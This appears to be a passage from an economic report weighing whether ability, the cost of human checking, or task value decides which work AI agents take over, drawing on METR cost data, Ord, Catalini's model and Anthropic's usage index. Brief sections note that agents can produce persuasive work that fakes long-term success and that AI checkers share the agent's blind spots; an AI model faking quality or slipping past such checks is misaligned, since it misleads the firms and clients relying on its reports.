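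The ability view is harder to distinguish from the view that checking costs set the order. Tests that score a model's code during training also help customers check its code later, so both views predict that coding will be automated early, and heavy use of coding agents isn't evidence for one over the other. Better evidence would come from tasks that models do well but people are slow to check.

### The newest model is always expensive

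Falling prices help buyers who are content with last year's ability, but those who need the best model always pay the most, and that cost is rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on a given benchmark has risen 3× to 18× a year, even as the price of any fixed score has fallen. Both can happen at once. If inference gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more than before.

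Each new generation of models can therefore start another period in which agents cost more than people before the last one has ended. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and can do new tasks at five times a person's cost. If prices fall tenfold a year, each of these periods lasts about eight months, so a buyer who always wants the newest abilities always pays more than a person would cost. For the price to fall below a person's before the next model arrives, each model would have to start at less than about 3.2 times a person's cost.

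Most buyers don't need the best model. A support agent that was good enough last year, for example, is still good enough. The exceptions are buyers whose opponents also use models. A trading firm wants a better model than its rivals have, and a bank's security team needs one at least as good as the attackers'. When their opponents upgrade, an older model becomes less valuable to them, however cheap it gets. Trading and security are two standard examples of valuable, risky work, and litigation is competitive in the same way. For these buyers, agents could stay expensive indefinitely, as Ord's argument requires.

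Many businesses do pay extra for some AI models. In September 2026, according to the news site Forkast, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.75 and $3.75 at an introductory rate. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's prices all year, and that only 3.6% of businesses on the spending platform Ramp used open-source or Chinese models. But businesses might avoid those models for security or convenience, and these figures don't show that they would pay more for an AI than for a person.

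Defenders of the ability view can reply that each expensive period is short and affects only the hardest tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model's cyber abilities six to seven months behind those of the best closed models. The rise in spending also matters less in the areas where agents are most useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher inference costs, but on the coding and maths benchmarks, the best models improved only 12% and 14% faster than the trend after adjusting for cost. Each comparison covers only five leading models.

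For some tasks, though, AI stays more expensive than people for a long time. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If a person would solve one for $5, o3 costs 600 times as much, and even if its price fell 13× a year, it would take two and a half years to match the person's.

Even if agents cost more than people for only a short time on each task, many tasks can be in that period at once. Suppose the number of tasks agents can do doubles every year, each new task starts at five times a person's cost, and prices fall tenfold a year. Then 38% of the tasks agents can do would have become possible within the last eight months and would still cost more to do with an agent than with a person. If most new tasks start well below a person's cost, as the 3% figure suggests, the share is far smaller. The view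 that ability sets the order therefore depends more on what agents cost when they can first do a task than on how fast the price falls afterwards.

Slow buyers may never pay the high price. If a law firm takes a year to approve and install an agent that starts at five times a lawyer's cost, and the agent's price falls tenfold a year, it will cost half as much as the lawyer by the time it is running. But ability doesn't fully set the order either, because two tasks that AI becomes able to do on the same day can be automated a year apart if one firm takes a year longer to get ready.

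## The view that the cost of checking sets the order

On the third view, human checking is the scarce input, and firms automate tasks in order of how cheaply a person can check the results. Two tasks may therefore be automated years apart because one is much easier to check. A programmer can run tests on a new function in seconds, but nobody can tell that quickly whether a ten-year supply contract will hold up. Catalini and colleagues model this by giving every task two costs, one for getting an agent to do it and one for checking what the agent did.

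### What it costs to automate and to check

The cost to automate a task is

c_A = H / (K(P + D))

Here *H* measures how many hard-to-measure things the task depends on, so it is low for sorting invoices and high for business strategy. *K* is compute, *P* is public knowledge and *D* is the firm's own data. Doubling the compute halves the cost of automating every task.

The cost to check the result is

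c_H = e·t/S

where *e* is the pay of the person who checks, *t* is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and *S* is the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out without waiting to see. Compute doesn't appear in this formula at all. As chips get cheaper and more plentiful, agents get cheaper to run, but people don't get any faster at checking them.

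The delay, *t*, ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running to years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay because an undetected error remains a liability until somebody finds it. Whoever approved the work is responsible for it throughout, and an expert charges for that responsibility as well as for the hours spent reading. One of their historical examples is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

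Making the cost strictly proportional to the delay seems too strong. It implies that checking a document costs ten times as much if an error would surface in ten years instead of one, even if the reviewer spends the same half hour on it. A lawyer can notice a missing clause by reading the contract, without waiting for a dispute. The formula suits flaws that reading can't reveal, such as a clause that causes trouble only in a dispute years later.

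### Four zones

An agent is worth using if it costs less than the worker it replaces (c_A < *w*). The firm can afford to check the agent's work if the cost of checking, c_H, is less than *B*, the most the firm will pay for it. These two tests divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Is the agent cheaper than a person? | Can the firm afford to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Fixing a small bug that existing tests cover |
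| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Running a fund with steady returns and a hidden risk of ruin |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-up to back |

Robots struggle with plumbing, but anybody can see whether a pipe still leaks. An agent could run an investment fund cheaply, but its results would look excellent for years whether or not the strategy was sound. The fund example comes from Catalini and colleagues, who compare it to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that looked brilliant by every available measure until it collapsed.

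Chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, and all belong in the safe industrial zone. Catalini and colleagues conclude that they caught on because checking them cost almost nothing compared with what they were worth.

That is a reasonable reading of the pattern, but they don't test it against other explanations. A bad picture also does little harm, so low stakes would have produced the same order. Differences in what models do well would have produced it too, since the web holds enormous numbers of conversations, pictures and programs for models to learn from.

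### When it pays not to check

In the model, firms use agents without affordable checking when

c_A < w and c_H ≥ B

In words, the agent is cheaper than the person, but checking its work costs more than the firm is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues derive that willingness to pay, *B*, from the firm's liability, meaning how much it pays for its agents' failures through lawsuits, fines, insurance premiums and lost reputation. A profit-seeking firm spends more on checking when its liability is greater. If liability is close to zero, the checking budget falls to the lowest feasible level, and the firm deploys the agents anyway.

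The two inequalities don't quite show that this is rational, because a firm that can't afford to check an agent could keep the person. To rule that out, the comparison has to include the losses the firm expects to bear. If ℓ is the share of any loss that falls on the firm, *L* is the stakes, and *q* and *h* are the chances of an undetected error by the unchecked agent and by the person, the unchecked agent beats the person when

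c_A + ℓqL < w + ℓhL

An unreviewed agent must also beat the same agent with a reviewer. In the earlier legal example, the agent costs $150, its review $200 and the lawyer $400. Errors get through in 1% of the lawyer's tasks and 2% of the reviewed agent's. Suppose they get through in 5% of the agent's tasks without review, and each error costs $100,000.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Unchecked agent | Checked agent | Lawyer |
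|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150 | $350 | $400 |
| 2% | $250 | $390 | $420 |
| 10% | $650 | $550 | $500 |
| 100% | $5,150 | $2,350 | $1,400 |

If the firm bears less than 6.25% of the loss, it uses the unchecked agent, and otherwise it keeps the lawyer. With these numbers, the checked agent is never the cheapest choice. Catalini and colleagues expect higher liability to make firms check more, but here it makes the firm stop using the agent. Liability leads to checking only if the review catches enough errors. If review brought errors down to the lawyer's 1%, the checked agent would be the cheapest option whenever the firm bore more than 5% of the loss.

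### From easy checks to expert work

Catalini and colleagues' account implies that firms will first automate work that is cheap to check. Competition will then push them to use agents for expert work that is too expensive to check, because a firm that waits for affordable checking loses business to one that doesn't.

The second part follows because the two costs change differently. In a simplified version of the model, the share of tasks on which agents are cheaper than people grows in proportion to compute until it reaches 100%. Suppose agents are cheaper on 20% of tasks and firms can afford to check 40%. If compute quadruples, agents become cheaper on 80% of tasks, but the share firms can afford to check stays at 40%. At least 40% of all tasks are then in the runaway risk zone.

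Experts could check some of this work, but their pay may rise faster than their speed. Suppose an expert has four times a novice's experience and so checks in a quarter of the time. If the expert's pay is eight times as high, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues use this higher cost to explain why difficult work with slow feedback goes unchecked. Taken literally, though, their formula implies that the firm should hire the novice, who does the same check for half the price. Their explanation therefore needs the extra assumption that only experts can spot some errors, which is plausible for a fund's hidden risks.

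Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by first doing it. In their model, if agents do half of the routine work and nobody makes up the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half and checking costs twice as much at a given wage. As evidence that this has begun, they cite a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. But today's senior lawyers and engineers will keep working for decades, so a shortage of juniors can't much affect which tasks firms automate first.

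The prediction about expert work is also narrower than it sounds. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying experts in health care, finance and defence, where the law or a regulator makes failure expensive. Firms there would start by giving agents drafting and case sorting, and hand over whole tasks later. This implies that agents will go unchecked where losses are large, slow to appear and borne by somebody else. A fund manager who collects fees on clients' money for years before the loss arrives fits this description well, unlike a bank that trades with its own money.

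The history of AI in dangerous settings gives some reason to doubt that competition will overcome caution. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI often spreads in such settings decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did far worse in hospitals than in tests by its maker, the health software company Epic. But hospitals had installed the tool before its weakness came to light, which suggests that caution does not always delay adoption.

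This assumes the agent is cheaper than the person. When it costs more, the task falls into one of the two zones where people keep the work. But Catalini and colleagues draw that line using a single wage, and wages differ, so an expensive agent can cost less than a lawyer but more than a support worker. The support work is also easier to check, because anyone can check a reply in a minute, while checking a contract takes another lawyer.

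So the well-paid work in which expensive agents undercut people is often the work that costs most to check. Agents could therefore take over some expert work before easily checked work that pays badly, which would reverse the predicted order. Programming should be automated early either way, because programmers are well paid and code can be tested quickly.

### Work that no program can score

An agent also has to do the work well enough for somebody to accept it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will.

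Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, point to the same gap. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but are weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

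If agents are bad at open-ended work, much of that work belongs in the pure tacit zone rather than the runaway risk zone. Firms would then leave it to people because agents can't do it, as the ability view holds, and the cost of checking wouldn't affect the decision.

Catalini and colleagues could reply that a firm may not notice how bad the work is. They describe work with slow feedback as hard to do but easy to fake, since an agent can produce a persuasive strategy or a good quarter's figures without the long-term success these are supposed to indicate. METR's researchers knew the subject well enough to see that the models' designs were useless when they read them. A company without such people might have accepted the designs. The gap in ability therefore protects high-stakes work from automation only where buyers can recognise bad work.

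### Dividing a task between AI and a person

A firm that can't trust an agent with a whole task can give it part of the task. Li and colleagues calculated when this is cheaper than full automation for 420 tasks that involve looking at things, such as inspecting baggage or identifying animals. They asked 3,778 people who knew the jobs how often workers make mistakes, and used the typical error rate as the standard the AI had to meet. They then estimated the cost of each level of accuracy by training an image model in 80 configurations, varying its size, the amount of training data and the number of categories it had to tell apart.

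Li and colleagues measure how much labour a less accurate system saves by how far it narrows down the answer. Identifying one species out of 512 takes nine yes-or-no questions, because each question can halve the candidates. If the AI narrows the list to eight, a person needs three more questions, so the AI has done two thirds of the work. This assumes that a person's time is proportional to the number of questions left. Psychology experiments support the assumption for simple choices, where reaction times rise in step with the uncertainty.

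When each firm has to build its own system, automation is cost-effective for only 10.8% of the wages spent on these visual tasks. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. When the whole economy shares one system for each task, the total rises to 99.6% because the cost of development is spread over every user. Full automation alone then accounts for 95.8%.

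These figures support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a mixture is often cheapest, but only for firms that build systems alone. Companies mostly rent agents that run on models shared by millions of customers, which is closer to the case where full automation is cheapest. Complexity still matters at intermediate scales. When firms in the same narrow industry share systems, they automate 24% of the work of airport security screeners, who sort images into a few categories, but only about 6% of the work of zoologists, who distinguish hundreds of species.

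The study also leaves out checking. In its model, a person finishes what the AI left undone, and an AI that meets the required error rate works unsupervised. But if the right species isn't among the eight on the AI's list, the person will choose a wrong one, and somebody has to look beyond the list to discover the mistake. The results are therefore little evidence on whether checking limits automation. If anything, they make the question more important, because checking may be the main human cost left once shared systems make production cheap.

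### Letting AI check AI

The obvious objection to the whole view is that AI can do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in their model. A firm can use whichever checker is cheaper, so its cost becomes

c_H* = min(e·t/S, x/K)

where *x* is the compute that an AI needs to check the task. As compute grows, x/K approaches zero, and sooner or later every task looks cheap to check.

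They reply that the agent and the checker may share blind spots. If both models learned from similar data, the checker will probably miss the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks. A checker that misses one mistake in ten, independently of the agent, lets mistakes through in 1% of tasks. If shared blind spots make it miss six in ten, mistakes get through in 6% of tasks, six times as many as a firm would expect if it assumed the checker was independent.

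In the model, AI checking multiplies the rate at which agents drift from what people want by a factor "much greater than 1". Catalini and colleagues assume this factor and don't measure it, so they identify a danger but don't show how large it is. Even in the example, the flawed checker cuts errors from 10% to 6%. It does harm only if the firm is falsely reassured and dismisses its human reviewers or gives agents riskier work.

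Firms can also make the checker less like the agent. Catalini and colleagues recommend using models from different developers and having people try to break the system. For some tasks, a firm can avoid the problem almost entirely. For example, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof has no training data, so it can't share any with the model that wrote the proof. Code is an intermediate case, since running a test is mechanical but an AI that writes both the code and the tests can overlook the same problem in both.

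Slow feedback is harder to overcome. In the formula, the delay, *t*, raises the cost of a human check but not of an AI check, as if nobody were responsible for the result once an AI had approved it. A second model can read a contract in seconds, but if the contract has a flaw that only a dispute will reveal, the firm or its client still carries the risk until then. AI checkers therefore speed up automation most where errors show up quickly, and much less in expert work where they take years to appear.

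## What an hour of agent work costs

The prediction that costly agents will go to the most valuable work only matters if agents cost more than people. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from METR, which gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and pays skilled people to do most of them for comparison. Ord concluded from METR's results in December 2025 that some agents already cost about as much per hour as an engineer, but METR's records of individual runs show agents costing about 3% as much as people.

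### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Ord first asked METR what its tests had cost. The totals were of little use because METR wants to find the best a model can do, so it keeps spending until the model stops improving, and sometimes long after. Ord instead used a chart on METR's page about GPT-5, which shows how each model's time horizon grows as its budget for a task increases.

The chart shows the cost of human work as a nearly straight line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves climb and then flatten, until extra spending adds almost nothing to the length of task they can complete.

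Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart. On the $10-an-hour line, a budget of $10 goes with a one-hour time horizon and a budget of $40 with a four-hour one. Because both axes are logarithmic, all these lines have a slope of 1, and the cheaper ones lie further to the left. For each model, Ord found the cheapest line that its curve touches and called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, doubling the budget more than doubles the time horizon, and beyond it the gain is smaller.

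Ord also marked a saturation point for each model, near the start of the flat stretch. There the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot, so increasing the budget by 10% lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

An engineer costs at least $120 an hour on this chart. Agents cost much less on small budgets, but not always near their limits.

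| Model | Hourly cost on a smaller budget | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |

GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and about $240 for a two-hour task, so it needs about 24 times the budget to handle a task less than three times as long. At its limit of 1.5 hours, o3 costs nearly three times as much as the engineer.

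Ord found that models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, agents will be able to do a task long before they are worth paying for, and that delay will grow.

The two most expensive models in the table both came from OpenAI, and Ord was puzzled that they cost so much more than models from Anthropic and xAI. METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and unusually expensive model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower and warned against relying on the comparison with human pay. At a fifth of the costs on the chart, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its limit and GPT-5 $24. A later METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and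 the others, which fits this explanation.

Epoch AI adds that Ord looked only at models that were among the best at release, so the analysis leaves out how much their prices fell afterward. At a five- to tenfold drop per year, even o3's $350 an hour would fall to the engineer's $120 within six to eight months.

### What individual runs cost

METR also publishes the number of tokens each run used, which is enough to estimate the run's cost ratio. The most relevant runs for each model are its successful ones on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its time horizon. Recent leading models completed these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost.

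This ratio did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Bills rose mainly because agents were doing longer tasks. An agent that costs $4 for a one-hour task and $32 for an eight-hour task costs $4 per hour in both cases.

An agent's affordable time horizon is the longest task on which it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding when the cost of each run is capped at a share of what a person would cost. With an engineer at $120 an hour, a cap of one thirty-second allows $7.50 for a two-hour task. From 2024 on, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was one thirty-second, one eighth or one quarter, or there was no cap. The tightest caps rule out some models, but enough others remain for the trend to continue. This suggests that higher spending per hour of work did not drive the progress, and that a firm with a tight budget would still have seen most of it.

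These costs are estimates because METR's data give only the total number of tokens. The calculation uses the average of the prices for reading and writing, as if agents did equal amounts of both. At Anthropic's current prices, an agent that reads twenty tokens for each one it writes would cost about 40% of the estimate. However, the estimates were reasonably close to the exact costs METR recorded for a few runs.

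In a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026), METR researcher David Rein also said that runs were limited to about 8 million tokens, and that using that many on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to make better use of extra inference.

The cost of human labor used in the ratio may be too high. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires probably take longer than professionals would in their own jobs, because they don't know the project. If an experienced employee on the same hourly pay could do the work in a third of the time, an agent that costs 3% as much as the hired person would still cost only 9% as much as the employee.

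A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. An agent might need many more attempts to produce an acceptable contract, or might never produce one, so the 3% figure isn't enough to determine what legal work costs.

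### Why the estimates are so far apart

GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But on the chart Ord used, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. The difference is mainly due to how METR calculates time horizons.

METR fits a single curve to an agent's results on tasks of every length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Success on a four-hour task raises the curve and so lengthens the time horizon, even if the horizon is still under two hours. The agent needs a large budget to complete the four-hour task, and Ord's method divides that budget by the shorter time horizon. If the four-hour task costs $20, the agent costs $5 an hour, but dividing $20 by a time horizon of 1.6 hours gives $12.50.

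The budget is also a maximum, and most runs stop well below it. With both problems, the method gives $5 to $59 an hour on METR's newer data, 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near each model's time horizon. An error that varies this much between models could also create a trend where none exists.

This is a convincing objection to using Ord's figures as the price of an hour's work. The figures are closer to the spending limit a firm would have to set in advance to get the most out of a model. Such limits matter because costs are hard to predict. Estrada (2026), published by McKinsey, reports an estimate by Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner there, that the same task can cost up to 30 times more in one run than in another. A firm with only one task has to budget for an expensive run, because it can't average the cost over a thousand tasks as a larger user could.

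Ord would probably not defend the figures strongly, because the original analysis listed its weaknesses, including the small number of models, and Ord asked METR to repeat it with better data.

### Paying for failures

The 3% figure leaves out failed runs. Among tasks of the same length, agents probably succeed more often on those that need less work, which would make successful runs cheaper than average. Counting failures raises the cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, but makes little difference for most other models. Even with failures counted, the ratio doesn't rise over time.

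At worst, failures could make GPT-5 almost nine times as expensive, but it would still cost far less than a person. Near its time horizon, it fails about once for every success. If each failure used up a $10 budget, a successful result would cost $11.29 instead of $1.29. On a task of an hour and a half, that is about $7.50 an hour, or 6% of the engineer's $120.

But trying again doesn't always help. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a firm gives such an agent 120 of these tasks, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. Each attempt costs 3% of a person's pay for the task, and checking the result takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task. The firm retries whatever failed. In the table, a cost of 1 is a person's pay for one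 task.

| Round | Attempts | New successes | Cost of inference | Cost with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Each new success saves the firm a person's pay for one task. With checking included, the third round costs 6.5 and saves only 5, so the firm should stop after two rounds and give the remaining 50 tasks to people. All three rounds would be worthwhile if checking were free. Inference is less than a quarter of the cost of each attempt, and the reviewer's time is the rest.

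A rule of thumb from Hämäläinen, reported by Estrada, supports the same conclusion. If a task takes a person an hour and checking takes six minutes, an agent can start to create value once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. At exactly 10%, the firm needs an average of ten attempts for each success, and ten checks take as long as doing the task by hand. The rule leaves out the cost of inference, but adding it at 3% of the person's pay raises the required success rate only to 13%. With that cost included, a half-hour check would raise the required rate to 53%. For work like METR's, then, the cost of checking affects whether an agent saves money more than the price of running it does.

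### When extra spending stops helping

Agents become more expensive than people on some open-ended work. METR (2026) measured this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and estimated that each further 1% cut takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run.

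GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, an improvement that would have cost about $3,750 in human labor. If its run used the full $10,000, it cost 2.7 times as much as people would have. The contest's maintainer thought that only about 60% of the gain came from changes worth keeping. Counting only those changes would raise the ratio to more than four.

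In most runs, 70% to 90% of that cost came from experiments on rented chips rather than inference, and METR thinks a better setup would need far fewer experiments. At those shares, inference in a $10,000 run would have cost $1,000 to $3,000, less than the $3,750 for people. So even here the cost ratio, which counts only inference, may have been below 1. But a firm that uses an agent for research also has to pay for the experiments, and an agent that runs them carelessly can easily cost more than a careful person.

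Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon also depends heavily on the estimate of what people would need to spend to achieve a 1% improvement. The horizon would be $120 if they needed $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test several newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

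The prediction about valuable work depends more on why the cost was high than on exactly how high it was. The agents mostly adjusted settings and soon ran out of good ideas. After that, extra spending achieved very little, and a firm would have done better to hire a person. Ord had in mind a different case, where an agent does excellent work at a very high price. A firm with a valuable problem has no reason to keep paying an agent that is stuck, unless nobody else is available and even a small gain is worth the money.

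### Why large bills don't prove high prices

Many companies nevertheless spent large amounts on AI in 2026. Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, as saying that compute for his team cost far more than its employees. In June, Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026) cited research by the payments company Ramp that put spending at the heaviest users at about $7,500 per employee a month. Uber had used up its annual AI budget within months and limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month.

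Catanzaro's comparison is the least informative about agents. He runs applied deep learning research, and a team like that probably also needs compute to train and test models, so its compute bill could exceed its payroll even if nobody used an agent.

The bills per employee have a different problem. They don't show how much work the agents did. An engineer can run several agents at once on separate tasks, and each one adds to the bill even if every task is cheap. The next table shows how much human work a monthly bill would buy at $120 an hour.

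| Monthly bill | Hours of human work if agents cost as much as people | Hours if agents cost 3% as much |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 12.5 | About 420 |
| $7,500 | 62.5 | About 2,080 |
| $150,000 | 1,250 | About 41,700 |

Spending $7,500 on agents buys as much work as thirteen engineers do in a month if agents cost 3% as much as people for the same work, but less than two weeks of one engineer's work if they cost the same. A company can't tell from its bill which is closer to the truth. It would have to record which tasks its agents completed and how long people would have taken to do them.

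Much of the spending behind the largest bills was probably wasteful. Some individuals ran up more than $150,000 in a month, according to Landymore. If agent work cost 3% as much as a person's, each would have received the work of about 260 full-time engineers, more than anyone could have reviewed or used. Some employers had encouraged this spending. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Both companies later dropped their rankings.

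Companies are spending more because agents use so many tokens, for instance when they repeatedly read and rewrite an entire codebase. Tokens themselves have not become more expensive. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023, as Estrada recalls, while Anthropic now lists $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model.

Using several agents on the same task also raises the bill, and it does increase the cost per unit of work. If each agent costs 3% of a person's pay, five agents that each attempt the whole task cost 15%, and about 33 cost as much as the person. Agents that divide the work can cost less, but they still have to read one another's results. A firm might accept the expense for a problem that one agent can't solve, so agents are more likely to cost more than people when they work in large teams than when they do ordinary coding.

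Uber's limit probably reflects doubts about what the tokens were achieving. One of its executives had said that the company couldn't see clear productivity gains to match the cost. If an employee's time is worth $120 an hour, spending $1,500 a month on AI breaks even when it saves 12.5 hours, a low bar for a tool that does hours of work for a few dollars. But the company only benefits if it needed the extra code and somebody could check it. A fixed allowance also gives employees a reason to use agents where they are most valuable, though for an Uber engineer that probably means a harder bug rather than a riskier kind of job.

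## Coding, customer support and AI research

The developers that sell AI models keep records of which tasks agents do, information that a company's AI bill doesn't include. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures show that coding came first by a wide margin. Customer support, which is neither well paid nor especially risky, also came early. AI research inside the developers' own laboratories, where a researcher's agents can cost as much as the researcher, best fits the prediction about valuable work.

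### What businesses use Claude for

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied a million requests that businesses and developers sent to Anthropic's model Claude in August 2025. The requests came through Anthropic's API, which lets customers' software call the model and for which they pay by the token. An automated system matched each request to a task in O\*NET, a US catalogue of the work each occupation involves.

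Tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs made up 44% of the requests, and office and administrative tasks about 10%. In 77% of cases, the customer handed Claude a whole task instead of working on it jointly. Claude wasn't necessarily acting as an agent in all of those cases, since asking for a single product description also counts as handing over a whole task.

Appel and colleagues measured each task's cost by dividing the average API cost of its requests by the average across all tasks, so a task with an index of 1.5 costs 50% more than average. They measured use by each task's share of requests. Across broad groups of occupations, a 1% higher cost went with about 3% more use, the opposite of what we would expect if price were holding businesses back. Computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet businesses used Claude for them far more.

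This comparison has few data points because O\*NET sorts all work into only about two dozen groups, and coding is expensive and popular enough to influence the result heavily. The counting method also gives coding more weight. Each record is one request and one reply, so a coding session with fifty replies can count as fifty records, while a single answer to a customer counts as one.

Appel and colleagues then compared tasks within the same occupational group, adjusting for how often people delegate each task in Claude's chat version. Tasks that cost 1% more were used 0.29% less. At that rate, halving the cost of a task would raise its use by about 22%, so businesses would spend 39% less on it. The researchers call this estimate preliminary. Costs differ between tasks mostly because some need more text than others, and tasks that need a lot of text may be rare for reasons unrelated to price.

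### Cheap enough not to matter, or valuable enough to pay for

The finding that businesses use Claude more for costlier tasks has two possible explanations. One is that price hardly matters. If one request costs 10 cents and saves a salesperson ten minutes, and another costs 15 cents and saves a programmer an hour, both are so cheap that the customer only needs to consider whether the answer is good. The other is that price matters a great deal, and coding may be one of the few uses valuable enough to justify it.

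Appel and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, though they also say that businesses probably choose tasks where automation creates enough value to exceed the API cost, which is closer to the second. A price cut should bring in a lot of less valuable work if price has been keeping it out, as the second explanation holds, but would change little if price hardly matters. The estimate of 0.29 points to the first explanation, as do METR's records of software tasks, in which an agent costs about 3% as much as a person. Prices would have to rise about thirtyfold before the agent cost as much as the engineer.

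However, the sample contains only tasks that somebody already pays Claude to do. If an agent cost ten times as much as a lawyer to negotiate a merger, nobody would buy it and the task would not appear in the data. The study therefore provides good evidence about why businesses prefer some affordable tasks to others, but little about how many tasks are too expensive to automate.

Later editions of the index add the pay of the people who normally do the work. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the average API task in February 2026 belonged to an occupation paying $50.70 an hour, compared with a US average wage of $37.30. The API figure had risen steadily. In the chat version, the figure fell from $49.30 to $47.90 over about a year, mainly because more people were asking simple questions about topics such as sports results and the weather.

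Businesses use Claude for work that pays above average, as expected under the "most valuable first" view. But programmers are well paid, so the average would be high even if coding had led for some other reason. The January edition gives reason to suspect that Claude's ability to do a job often doesn't match what the job pays. Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of the jobs of both data entry clerks and database architects, who earn very different wages. It also found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer.

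### Why coding led

High wages can bring automation forward even when agents are cheap. Suppose an agent costs $3.60 for work that would take a person an hour, and checking the result takes the person six minutes. For an engineer at $120 an hour, the total cost is $15.60, a saving of $104.40. For a support worker at $25 an hour, it is $6.10, a saving of $18.90. Both tasks are worth automating, but if connecting the agent to the firm's systems costs $100,000, the project breaks even after about 960 hours of engineering work or 5,300 hours of support. A firm that can manage only one project at a time should start with engineering. Unlike Ord's argument, this one holds however cheap the agent is.

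Programmers can also check code quickly by running tests, and they can usually undo an agent's mistake by going back to an earlier version. If a colleague catches a bug before release, fixing it takes a few minutes. The same bug in a bank's live payment system could cost millions, and restoring the old code won't bring back customer records that the agent has deleted. But most coding happens before release, so it combines high pay with low stakes, which is rare. Coding's early lead is therefore evidence that wages or easy checking matter, but not that risky work gets automated first.

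Access to information also helped, because an agent can read a whole software project in one place. Appel and colleagues contrast this with planning a sales strategy for an important customer, which depends partly on what account managers remember but never wrote down. Across the tasks in their data, inputs three times as long went with only about 50% more output, so complex work needs disproportionately more background. A firm whose background material is scattered has to collect it first, and neither the price of inference nor the cost of checking includes that expense.

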